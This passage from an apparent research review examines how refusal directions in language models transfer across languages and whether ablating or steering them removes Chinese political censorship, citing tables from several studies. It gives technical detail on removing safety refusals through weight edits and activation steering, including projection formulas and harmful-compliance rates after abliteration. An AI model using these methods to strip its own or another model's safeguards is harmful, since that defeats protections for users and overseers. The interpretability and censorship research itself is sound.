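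Wang and colleagues' results for Yoruba fit this account. Directions computed in Yoruba transferred poorly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and somewhat better in Gemma-2-9B, which refused more of the Yoruba requests than the other two.

Refusal directions are nearly parallel for some languages in a model, but not for all. At layer 30, from which Ivanova took the English direction, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with it, but the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. Bashkir's difference of means resembled the English direction more at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's did so around layers 20 to 25. The model may represent refusal at a different depth in these languages, which might also explain how the Tajik direction removed some English refusals despite being nearly at a right angle to the English direction at layer 30.

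Harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped more in the poor source languages. The silhouette score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. However, the score predicts which languages are good sources no more reliably than it predicts refusals. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba scored higher than Chinese, even though Chinese is a good source language.

The model seldom refuses in Bashkir and Tajik, but it has probably also seen little text in them, and either could make a direction computed in these languages fail. Belarusian has far fewer resources than English and still gave a good direction, which suggests that the rarity of refusals is the cause. But a training experiment suggests that how well a model knows the source language matters too. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026)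 trained an abliterated 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse again, using 2,889 examples in one language at a time. After training in English, the model gave harmful answers to at most 6.2% of requests in any of 12 European languages. After training in Latvian, it gave them to only 8% of requests in Latvian, but 35% in English and 33% in Polish. Each language supplied the same number of refusals, so a shortage of refusals in the training data cannot explain the difference. However, training changes much more than one direction, so this evidence is indirect.

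### Languages with state-aligned answers instead of refusals

None of these experiments used political prompts, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A model such as Qwen2-7B, which seldom refuses political questions in Chinese, would produce few Chinese refusals from which to compute a direction. Even though the model reads Chinese well, Chinese would be a poor source language for removing its political refusals, and English would be better. For GLM-Z1, which refused political questions only in Chinese, Chinese would be the better source.

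Bashkir is an imperfect comparison for Chinese. The model barely separates harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir, but in Chinese it may separate sensitive questions from neutral ones very clearly, because it answers the sensitive ones with the official account. The difference of means would be large, but it would reflect the subject or the official account rather than refusal. Ablating it might change the model's Chinese answers without affecting its refusals in English.

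Two parts of the method would also stop working. A refusal score cannot rank candidate directions if the model rarely refuses, so researchers would have to score the content of the answers instead. State-aligned answers count as compliance, so a model that always gives them has a compliance rate of 100% before ablation, which makes the denominator of Δ zero and Δ undefined.

### Uneven results in well-supported languages

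A direction can also appear to work unevenly across languages in which the model normally refuses. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested two abliterated Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, before retraining them. They gave the models 1,400 harmful prompts per language and measured the share that got a harmful answer. The table compares some of their results with those for the ordinary Llama models. The Δ values come from applying the formula above to these shares.

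| Language | 8B: before → after | Δ | 70B: before → after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2.3% → 79.0% | 0.78 | 3.3% → 88.9% | 0.89 |
| English | 0.6% → 74.7% | 0.75 | 3.3% → 81.1% | 0.80 |
| French | 1.6% → 49.7% | 0.49 | 0.9% → 55.1% | 0.55 |
| Latvian | 34.6% → 53.9% | 0.30 | 5.6% → 57.3% | 0.55 |
| German | 0.7% → 26.2% | 0.26 | 0.4% → 49.8% | 0.50 |

German changed least in the smaller model, although it has plenty of training text and had almost no harmful answers before the edit. Wang and colleagues raised compliance in German to nearly 90% or higher in Llama-3.1-8B, but they counted any answer that was not a refusal, while Krasnodębska and colleagues counted only harmful answers. The two results may be compatible, because a model that stops refusing but gives vague or cautious answers would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

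The experiment also provides little evidence about transfer between particular languages, because another developer had abliterated the models and the paper does not state which language the direction came from. The experiment does show that a ready-made abliterated model can behave very differently across languages, even among those in which the original model refused almost everything.

### Safety features and the language of the reply

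Removing a direction may also affect more than refusal. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used sparse autoencoders to divide activations into features, then measured how much the features that predict a harmful or harmless reply (safety features) overlap with those that identify the prompt's language. They calculated each safety feature's cosine similarity to the closest language feature and averaged the results. They call a high average "entanglement."

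In late layers, where the safety features were most informative, the average for features that predict harmful replies was 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 0.1 in Gemma-2-9B. Removing five of these features in Hindi reduced harmful replies more in the two models with higher averages, from 51% to 20% in Qwen and from 27% to 8% in Llama, compared with 11% to 8% in Gemma. But Qwen and Llama also wrote much less of their output in Hindi, and only 79% and 76% of their replies remained fully fluent, compared with 95% for Gemma. The AI judges were told to count incoherent replies as harmless, so damage to the model may account for some of the apparent gain in safety.

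When Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the corresponding features in Llama on a second set of prompts, harmful replies fell by about 7 percentage points in both English and Chinese. The share of output in the expected language fell by 4 points in English and 22.5 in Chinese. Entanglement, which was 0.18 in English and 0.41 in Chinese, predicted this larger side effect in Chinese. It was not an exact predictor, because Vietnamese was more entangled than Chinese but its share of output in the expected language fell less.

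Replacing Vietnamese features with Chinese ones made Qwen largely stop writing in Vietnamese. When the features were chosen to be nearly at right angles to the language features, the same replacement left the output language almost unchanged, but it reduced harmful replies by 2.4 points instead of 4.0.

Wang and colleagues' ablation experiments do not support Upadhyaya and Sikdar's conclusion that refusal is universal only in models with low entanglement. English and Chinese directions ended most refusals in the same three models, including the two with high entanglement. The further inference that refusal should transfer less easily than harm detection does not fit all of Upadhyaya and Sikdar's own data. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, features were more similar across languages for harmless replies, which include refusals, than for harmful ones. Entanglement seems to predict what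 else an edit changes better than it predicts whether refusals disappear.

That could still mislead someone testing for political censorship. If an edited model answers a Chinese question in English, the answer may be more factual simply because the model is now writing in English.

### Literal translations and culturally adapted prompts

Most multilingual tests translate English prompts literally, but people often express the same idea differently in another language. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference in wording matters in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them in more natural local wording.

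For each language, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones at layer 16. They then measured how much of the English refusal direction the result contained:

retained component = (r_Englishᵀ r_target) / (r_Englishᵀ r_English)

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in the target language move as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. The table lists the values for literal prompts first, then those for adapted prompts.

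| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Changing the language had a much larger effect than adapting the wording. Adapted prompts retained less of the English direction than literal ones in 10 of the 12 cases, but never by more than about 3 percentage points. Within each language, the directions from literal and adapted prompts were almost parallel, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996. This may be because some of the adaptations were very small. In one Swahili request for help in opening a fake bank account, the only change was a different word for "fake".

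The models' average probability of starting a stock refusal was also about the same for both versions, at 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones. The models often produced repetitive or garbled text in these languages, and the probability measure misses refusals in unexpected words or languages.

The low retained components most directly challenge the finding that the directions are nearly parallel, but the method may make them look lower than they are. Wang and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into every language, whereas Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from different datasets, including parallel sentences for Twi and general instruction data for Hausa. The difference between their harmful and safe prompts therefore includes differences between the datasets, which could turn the computed direction away from the English one. Oppong and colleagues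 also used a fixed layer and did not ablate or add any direction. Those interventions matter because Ivanova found that the English direction removed most refusals in Bashkir even though the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it.

Political prompts could be more sensitive to wording. A direction computed from literal translations might respond less to a euphemism such as "three years of difficulty" for the Great Chinese Famine, but these experiments did not test such euphemisms.

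### Refusal rates and steering in African languages

It would be useful to know in advance where a direction will fail. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, proposes using the model's refusal rate before steering. Faruna tried to restore refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, all spoken in Nigeria, and also tested Swahili and Arabic. The method uses an English refusal direction and raises each activation's component along it to a minimum value α:

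x' = x + max(0, α − r̂ᵀx) r̂

Unlike ordinary steering, this method leaves an activation unchanged if its component along the direction is already large enough. Faruna reports that the method has little effect when the model originally refuses less than 15% of harmful requests, and that it fails or backfires when the model refuses more than 60%. Elsewhere in the paper, Faruna gives the usable range as 10% to 65%.

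The table covers two of the four models. In Llama-3-8B, Faruna used the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature, because the ordinary difference of means also made the model refuse nearly all harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, Faruna used the difference of means at the highest strength tested. Drift, measured in Llama-3-8B, is 1 minus the cosine between the model's average activations on harmful prompts in English and in the target language.

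| Language | Drift | Llama: refusals before | Llama: change in points | Qwen: refusals before | Qwen: change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.41 | 30% | +70 | 22% | +38 |
| Igala | 0.55 | 16% | +62 | 2% | +49 |
| Hausa | 0.60 | 22% | +53 | 4% | +51 |
| Arabic | 0.90 | 90% | −48 | 11% | −10 |
| Yoruba | 0.95 | 14% | +6 | 1% | +35 |
| Swahili | 0.95 | 46% | +20 | 2% | +11 |

These numbers do not support the lower threshold. In Llama, Yoruba and Igala had almost the same refusal rate before steering, but refusals rose by 6 points in one and 62 in the other. In Qwen, the Igala refusal rate started at 2% and rose by 49 points, while the model refused only 6% of harmless Igala requests. In Llama-3.1-70B, refusals rose by 100 points in both Yoruba and Igala, so the model must have refused nothing in either language before. The only evidence for the upper threshold is Arabic, which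 also got worse in Qwen, where its refusal rate started at 11%.

Drift fits the Llama results better. The three languages with the lowest drift gained the most, and among them the gain shrank as drift rose. The three with the highest drift gained little or got worse. With only six languages, this could be a coincidence. Drift also measures differences between whole activations rather than between refusal directions, so it includes everything that distinguishes the languages, not just how the model represents harm.

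The gains in the smaller models also overstate how much safety was recovered. Faruna read a sample of the replies and found that most of these models' apparent refusals were expressions of uncertainty about the language. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of the flagged Yoruba replies and 84% of the flagged Igala replies were genuine refusals.

Faruna attributes the failure in Arabic to a geometric mismatch with English, but Wang and colleagues classed Arabic among the safety-aligned languages and found that English directions transferred to it. Even before steering, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused about 84% of harmful Arabic requests, while Faruna found that it refused 11%. The same model is unlikely to differ so much unless the studies used very different prompts or counted refusals differently. Either difference could also explain why steering seemed to fail in Faruna's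 study.

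## Can ablation remove political censorship within one language?

Editing a model along a single direction can end most of its political refusals, at least in English, but it is less reliable at making the model answer accurately. Some edited models do, while others give the official account or describe the wrong event, depending on the subject and on how much of the direction the researcher subtracts. Researchers have mostly used English prompts or not stated the language, and in the main ablation experiments they do not report what a model says in Chinese after they remove its political direction.

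### How many refusals disappear

Frank removed a political direction from Qwen3-8B, GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, and reports that political refusals stopped in all four. The 48 prompts used to find the direction and the questions used to test it seem to have been in English, because Frank describes the Chinese questions as a separate set.

In Qwen3-8B, most refusals remained at a strength of 2, none remained at 8, and the text began to lose coherence at 20. Frank did not test exact removal of the component along the direction, and even the weakest of these edits reverses that component.

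The evidence is weaker than the result suggests. Frank chose the strength of the edit using prompts that overlapped with those used to measure its effect. A repeat with ten separate prompts found almost no refusals after the edit, but it cannot show that the edit removes refusals, because the model had refused none of those prompts beforehand.

As controls, Frank ablated a random direction and directions for sentiment and formality, each at six layers. Qwen3-8B refused 17 of 72 prompts without any edit, and no control changed that count by more than two. The other models refused too few prompts for a clear comparison. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, refused two of 48, and one control changed the count by two.

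The effect also depended on the prompts used to compute the direction. A direction focused on Tiananmen cut refusals in Qwen3-8B from about 100% to 0%. When Frank computed the direction from questions on eight topics instead, refusals across the larger test set fell only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. This removed about four of the 17 refusals, while the controls changed the count by at most two. Frank suggests that mixing topics dilutes the direction's effect on each one. A direction that ends refusals about Tiananmen may therefore have little effect on refusals about Tibet.

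In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) obtained a much larger reduction across many topics by using far more prompts. Their main model was Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an 80-billion-parameter Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The main text does not state the language of the prompts, but its examples are in English.

They first had the model answer each prompt five times. A second model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal (+1) or not (−1). They averaged the labels, giving more weight to answers the first model was more likely to produce, and counted the prompt as refused if the average was positive. The judge also labelled deflections and state-aligned answers as refusals, so the refusal rate covers more kinds of censorship than explicit refusals.

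They then adjusted the usual difference of means:

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (mean(refused) − mean(answered))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on answered prompts, which measures how much those activations vary, and λ is a small constant (0.01) that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the two averages differ by (3, 4), and the activations on answered prompts have a variance of 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation. The adjusted difference is about (0.33, 3.96), which points almost entirely along the second dimension. The adjustment shrinks the first dimension more because answered prompts vary widely there.

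The best version for the 80-billion-parameter model also weighted prompts by their refusal scores and subtracted a small multiple of the direction at 16 layers. The table shows results for this model and two smaller ones. The political rate includes state-aligned answers, and the last column covers 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse.

| Model | Political prompts refused, before → after | Harmful requests refused, before → after |
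|---|---|---|
| 80B Thinking | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B Instruct | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues regard the 23.8% as complete removal, because some of the 340 political prompts call for insurrection, which a model might reasonably refuse. They suggest that the large model distinguishes political refusals from safety refusals, while the small models represent both in similar ways.

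Besides size, the result depends on how the ablated direction is computed. When it was a plain difference of means from a narrower set of questions about China, the large model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99% to 81%. Even the best version lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 77% to 68%.

These results come from activation steering, not ablation. The method included an option to remove the existing component before steering, but the automatic search for the best settings never selected it.

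### What the models answer instead

García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure whether the new answers were true. Frank used human raters to assess accuracy and found a small improvement. Across a panel of models, accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 before political ablation to 17 of 32 after. Partly factual answers rose from 5 to 7, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4.

Frank concludes that GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini answer factually once the political direction is removed. Most of the panel's answers were accurate or partly factual both before and after the ablation. The ablation did no obvious damage, but the models censored so little in English that the test is weak evidence of how well ablation would work on a heavily censored model.

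Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but gave almost no accurate answers. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao Zedong invited criticism of the party. Frank ablated the political direction and the refusal direction separately, and the table compares the model's answers in each case.

| Answer from Qwen3-8B | Political direction ablated (96 answers) | Refusal direction ablated (48 answers) |
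|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| General text that loses the subject | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| State-aligned evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank says that 72% of the answers after political ablation named a wrong event or a wrong date, but the table gives only 59% for those two categories. The higher figure seems to include answers that strayed from the subject into general text.

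Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores facts about an event along the same direction that triggers censorship. If so, removing that direction removes both the signal that the subject is sensitive and the knowledge that Tiananmen is in China.

The mistake may also come from the way Frank computed the direction. The control prompts covered comparable subjects unconnected to the Chinese state, so the political direction partly separates Chinese subjects from foreign ones. Reversing it could push a question about a Chinese event towards a foreign event such as Pearl Harbor. The answers also come from the whole range of strengths, including those at which the text broke down. Neither point explains why the other models did not make the same mistake.

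Later results from the same model suggest that the knowledge survives. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, subtracted a fixed multiple of a political direction instead of scaling each prompt's component along it. The study used 120 sensitive prompts on 15 topics, each with a matched control such as a question about the Berlin Wall in 1989. The published examples are in English. As the subtraction strength increased, the model's responses about Tiananmen changed from refusals to evasions and then to factual answers. The model refused all eight Tiananmen prompts at first and none once the strength reached 35.

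Three AI judges classified each answer by majority vote as a refusal, an evasion, state-aligned, factual, harmful or incoherent. They had no category for invented events, so they might have labeled a fluent account of the wrong event as factual. In the one published excerpt, the edited model calls Tiananmen Square the site of "significant political events" in 1989, and the excerpt ends before any mention of the killings.

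The follow-up also shows that little of Qwen3-8B's English censorship took the form of refusal. The judges classed 80 of the unedited model's 120 answers as factual, 18 as state-aligned and nine as refusals, eight of which were about Tiananmen. The state-aligned answers were mostly about Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and Falun Gong. Frank does not report whether subtracting the direction made those answers factual.

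With the direction added at the highest strength, the model refused 75% of the questions about Xinjiang and about internal party politics. It never refused the ones about Hong Kong or Falun Gong, but gave state-aligned answers instead. Adding the same direction can therefore lead to either refusals or state-aligned answers, so subtracting it could plausibly reduce both.

### How much of the direction to subtract

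The 2026 blog post on Qwen3.5-9B covers a harder case, because this model gives state-aligned answers even in English. Subtracting a political direction produced factual answers only within a narrow range of strengths. Beyond that range, the model returned to a denial it had learned in training. The steering tests were probably in English, since the post's experiments on the Chinese tokens in the model's middle layers used English prompts.

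The effect of steering varied widely by topic. It moved about 86% of the answers on Hong Kong away from propaganda, but only about 9% of those on Taiwan. These figures are upper limits on how often steering produced factual answers, because an answer that is no longer propaganda may still not be factual.

The return to denial means that subtracting more is not always better. Someone who tries only one strength could conclude that a direction has no effect on a model when a lower strength would have worked. In Qwen3-8B, however, the judges still called an answer about Tiananmen factual at the highest strength Frank tested.

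The right strength may also depend on the language of the prompt. In a preliminary comparison of 16 prompt pairs, Frank found that questions about Tiananmen and about Xi Jinping and the party produced a stronger internal signal in Qwen3-8B when asked in Chinese than in English. Harmless topics showed no such difference. Frank measured only the signal and did not report steering the model in Chinese.

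Suppose sensitive questions have a component of 4 along the political direction in English and 7 in Chinese, and the model gives facts only when steering leaves a component between 0 and 2. Steering would then have to subtract between 2 and 4 in English but between 5 and 7 in Chinese, so no single amount would work in both languages. Exact ablation avoids this problem because it brings both components to 0.

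Frank reports no test of ablating the political direction on Chinese prompts. The only edited models whose Chinese answers are given had an unrelated control direction ablated instead. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B gave mostly propaganda in Chinese, so there was much more censorship to remove than in English.

### Models that skip their reasoning

Reasoning models can also censor by skipping their reasoning. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied three small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On political prompts, these models often closed the reasoning section immediately and answered, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression".

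The study compared 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government with 513 harmful requests. It describes the content of the political prompts in English but does not clearly state the language they were written in.

| Model size | Refused: harmful | Refused: political | Skipped reasoning: harmful | Skipped reasoning: political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% |
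| 7B | 23.0% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| 32B | 25.7% | 43.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% |

The models skipped their reasoning on nearly all the political prompts they refused, but they skipped it far more often than they refused. On about 44% of political prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning but still gave an answer. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often followed the government's position. Skipped reasoning is therefore a sign of censorship that counting only refusals would miss.

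The 7-billion-parameter model refused none of Frank's 32 English questions. Its much higher refusal rate here is probably due to the prompts. One of the two collections consists of questions that its creator selected because Qwen2-7B-Instruct had refused them.

Thought suppression is easy to measure because the model's first token after the marker that opens the reasoning section reveals what it will do. A double line break means that the section will close at once, and a single one means that the model will reason:

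suppression score = P(double line break) − P(single line break)

Cyberey and Evans used this score to weight the prompts when they computed a direction. They then replaced each activation's component along that direction:

x' = x − r̂ r̂ᵀ(x − m) + λk r̂

Here m is the average activation on prompts with a score near 0, k sets the scale, and λ controls the strength. Setting λ = 0 moves every prompt to the neutral level, and the model was then about equally likely to reason or to skip its reasoning. It reasoned reliably only when λ was negative.

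This is consistent with the finding that plain ablation ends most refusals, because the two operations set the component to different values. In the earlier example, harmful prompts averaged 7 along the direction and harmless prompts averaged 2. Prompts on which the model is undecided might lie at about 4.5. Setting every prompt's component to 4.5 would therefore leave the model undecided, whereas plain ablation sets it to 0, which is below the average for harmless prompts.

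The published examples show that the model contained more information than its original answers gave. With λ = −1, it explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject and mentioned political suppression and government censorship. When asked about Taiwan, the unedited model skipped its reasoning and defended the one-China principle. With λ = −0.5, it reasoned and acknowledged that the issue was complex, and with λ = −1.5, it called Taiwan an independent nation.

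That sequence looks more like a gradual change of position than the release of one hidden answer. Taiwan governs itself, but whether it is an independent nation is disputed, and a stronger edit moved the model from one side of that dispute to the other. Cyberey and Evans measured how often steering restored the reasoning, but they give only examples of the answers' content.

### Abliterated models compared with other methods

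*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of factual content. The researchers compared abliterated versions of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with several other methods of eliciting censored information. They asked each of 90 questions on 12 topics ten times and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that answers such questions freely, and another model verified them.

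The published questions are in English. Another developer made the abliterated models by removing a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts, so the edit used no political direction. The developer then lightly retrained the models to repair any damage. Casademunt and colleagues do not state the language of the harmful and harmless prompts.

The other methods also leave the political subject out of their data. One puts 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question. Another drops the chat format and has the model continue a transcript in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored Chinese AI. Honesty training uses examples in which an assistant answers honestly or admits to deception, and honesty steering adds a direction that separates truthful from deceptive instructions.

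In the table, "facts" is the average share of established facts mentioned in an answer, and "false" is the share of answers that contradicted at least one of those facts.

| Method | 32B: facts | 32B: false | 32B: refusals | 8B: facts | 8B: false | 8B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| Abliteration | 61.2% | 23.4% | 0.8% | 24.5% | 57.8% | 0.6% |
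| Honesty steering | 61.8% | 24.8% | 2.2% | 23.0% | 46.4% | 9.7% |
| 16 truthful examples | 72.3% | 20.7% | 4.6% | 33.7% | 48.4% | 13.1% |
| Transcript continuation | 53.5% | 16.9% | 5.2% | 29.2% | 29.4% | 5.1% |
| Honesty training | 55.4% | 32.9% | 4.1% | 52.3% | 37.0% | 0.9% |

Abliteration nearly eliminated refusals in both models. In the smaller one, refusals fell by 17 percentage points, but answers containing a false statement rose by about 12 points. The model probably gave false answers to many of the questions it had previously refused, although this can't be confirmed without comparing its responses to each question.

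The edit still drew out more facts. Casademunt and colleagues pooled the smaller model's ten answers to each question. After the edit, the share of facts that the answers stated more often than they contradicted rose from about 27% to 43%, and the share that they contradicted more often fell from 44% to 38%. Someone who asked the abliterated model the same question repeatedly would learn more than from the original model, but would still read many false claims.

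Abliteration worked better in the larger model, where false answers fell by 13 points even though there were few refusals to remove. This suggests that an edit aimed at refusal can also reduce state-aligned answers. However, Casademunt and colleagues found that even retraining on ordinary chat data made the models more truthful, so the developer's repair training may explain part of the drop.

The choice of questions put abliteration at a disadvantage. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and selected those on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, using a score that favoured questions that drew falsehoods over those that drew refusals. They expect that abliteration would easily have performed best on questions the model always refuses. The best method therefore depends on whether a model censors by refusing or by stating falsehoods.

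Facts can sometimes be recovered without access to the weights. Casademunt and colleagues also tried the truthful examples on DeepSeek-R1-0528, which was too large for them to edit. The share of facts in its answers rose from 15% to 74%. The examples were about other subjects, so the model must already have contained the facts.

### Which direction has to transfer

As in Qwen3-8B, the political and harm-refusal directions are almost at right angles in DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, where Frank found cosines mostly within 0.06 of zero. In GLM-4, the cosine was 0.93 in early layers but fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political prompts. Even so, political refusals can depend on the harm-refusal direction, since the abliterated Qwen3-VL-8B lost nearly all of them without any edit to a political direction. Frank's ablation of the harm-refusal direction in Qwen3-8B was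 much less effective, leaving 35% refusals and no fully accurate answers, although Frank elsewhere describes it as removing political censorship. Transferring the harm-refusal direction may be enough to end refusals in a second language in some models, and there is good evidence that this direction transfers between English and Chinese. Replacing state-aligned answers with facts is more likely to require the political direction to transfer as well, and experiments with harmful requests cannot show whether it does.

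## Does a direction computed in one language remove censorship in another?

A direction computed in one language probably removes many refusals in another, but no published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would compute a political direction from Chinese prompts and ablate it while the model answers in English, or the reverse. The closest evidence comes from two Qwen models that were edited with a single direction and then questioned in Chinese and English. The edits ended most or all refusals, but the models still gave state-aligned answers in both languages.

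### The first test, on Qwen2-7B

Lin made the first attempt in 2024, described in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*. Lin drew up sensitive questions with the help of GPT-4o and Claude and kept those that Qwen2-7B-Instruct reliably refused. Claude then translated these into Simplified Chinese, and Lin asked them again. The model refused over 80% less often in Chinese, but its answers were often untrue. For example, it refused to answer a question in English about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in 2022, but when asked in Chinese, it told a story about a woman in the 1930s who resisted an arranged marriage.

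Lin then took a direction from layer 16 and removed it from the model's weights. The refusal rate on a set of about 95 questions fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, while the average score on a general benchmark barely changed (from 43.5% to 42.9%).

The 95 questions were not all in English. The model card, AUGMXNT's *Qwen2-7B-Instruct-deccp* (AUGMXNT is the account under which Lin published the model), lists the 20 questions that the edited model still refused. Fourteen are in English and six in Chinese. Lin does not give the full split, but if the set contains every question that the model refused in either language, one can put a limit on it. With E English questions and C Chinese ones,

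E + C ≈ 95 and C < 0.2 × E, so C < 95/6 ≈ 16

The set then had at most about 15 Chinese questions and at least about 80 English ones. The edited model still refused at least 6 of 15 in Chinese (40%) and at most 14 of 80 in English (17.5%), so the edit seems to have worked less well in Chinese. But the difference may come from the subjects of the questions. The set includes only questions that the model refused before the edit, and it seldom refused in Chinese, so the Chinese questions are probably the most sensitive ones. Five of the six remaining Chinese refusals concern matters that the edited model also refused to discuss in English, such as the key figures in the Tiananmen protests. The sixth concerns the Sitong Bridge protest.

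According to *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*, the code computes the direction from two text files of prompts called "harmful" and "harmless", which users should edit as they see fit. Lin does not give the language of the prompts in these notes, the write-up or the model card, so it is unclear whether any of this counts as transfer. If the prompts were all in English, the edit carried over to more than half of the Chinese questions at best. If they were in both languages, the experiment did not test transfer.

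Lin found that the English answers that replaced the refusals tended to mirror the Chinese ones, so they were often no more accurate. Before the edit, the model always refused to answer the English question about the Uyghur camps, and in Chinese it denied that they existed. After the edit, it gave almost the same denial in English, claiming that people with ulterior motives had invented the camps to destabilise Xinjiang and hold back China.

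The denial did not necessarily come from Chinese. Before the edit, Lin had asked the model three times in English what was happening to the Uyghurs. It defended the government's policies twice and refused to answer once. The unedited model could already give the official account in English, so the edit may only have made that account more common by removing refusals.

For comparison, Lin put the same 20 questions to Dolphin, a model that other developers had fine-tuned from the base version of Qwen2, which lacks Alibaba's post-training. Dolphin did not refuse any of them, including the six in Chinese, though it got some answers wrong. On the camps, it reported accusations that China had detained more than a million people and gave the government's denial. The base model may already have contained this information, or Dolphin may have learned it from its new training data.

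### Two abliterated models and questions about Taiwan

A much more detailed test followed in October 2026, when *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared two models with abliterated versions published by members of the open-weight community. The models were Nemotron 3.5 Bolt ("Bolt" below), from the American company NVIDIA, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Ko used copies compressed to about two bits per weight, small enough for a desktop computer, and kept the software and settings the same within each pair. A comparison of the files confirmed that the versions differed only in the weight matrices the editors had declared, 100 in Bolt and 144 in Qwen.

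The Qwen edit changes the matrices that write to the residual stream. The Bolt edit changes matrices that read from it:

W' = W − λ(W r̂)r̂ᵀ

With λ = 1, W'x equals W(x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)), so the output of each edited matrix no longer depends on its input's component along the direction, although that component is still in the residual stream. Rounding in the file format undid part of this edit, leaving only about half of the intended removal in 28 of the 100 matrices.

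Ko tested the models on 22 pairs of statements: 16 about Taiwan's status, three about the 1989 crackdown and three controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. In the political pairs, one statement gives Beijing's position and the other contradicts it, as in "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" and "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China". Each pair exists in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English. A program produced the Simplified version by converting the Traditional one character by character, so the wording of the two is identical. The model had to say whether each statement was true, answering only yes or no, and Ko scored each pair:

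score = P(yes to the opposing statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)

A score of +1 means the model always rejects Beijing's position, −1 means it always accepts it, and 0 means it favours neither statement. A general tendency to say yes raises both probabilities, so it largely cancels out.

The table gives the average scores before and after abliteration.

| Model and subject | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
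|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, Taiwan | +0.58 → +0.61 | +0.05 → +0.11 | +0.57 → +0.62 |
| Bolt, 1989 | +0.34 → +0.43 | +0.20 → +0.30 | +0.43 → +0.49 |
| Qwen, Taiwan | −0.07 → +0.20 | −0.36 → −0.15 | −0.15 → +0.20 |
| Qwen, 1989 | +0.09 → +0.52 | −0.01 → +0.42 | +0.06 → +0.67 |

All four models scored between +0.92 and +0.99 on the control pairs in every script, so the low scores in Simplified Chinese are not due to difficulty reading it.

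### Bolt: the script mattered more than the edit

The unedited Bolt's probability of answering yes to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" was 91% in Simplified characters, 6% in Traditional characters and 3% in English. Abliteration barely changed this pattern. Across the Taiwan and 1989 pairs combined, it raised the score by at most 0.06 in any script.

Much of the change was a greater tendency to answer yes. In Traditional Chinese, the probability of a yes to "Is Taiwan a country?" rose from 22% to 51%, but the probability of a yes to one version of "Is Taiwan part of the PRC?" also rose, from 42% to 60%. In a small pilot with single answers, Ko had seen the reply to the PRC question change from no to yes. Ko suspected that abliteration had exposed a hidden pro-Beijing view, but the paired statements did not support this.

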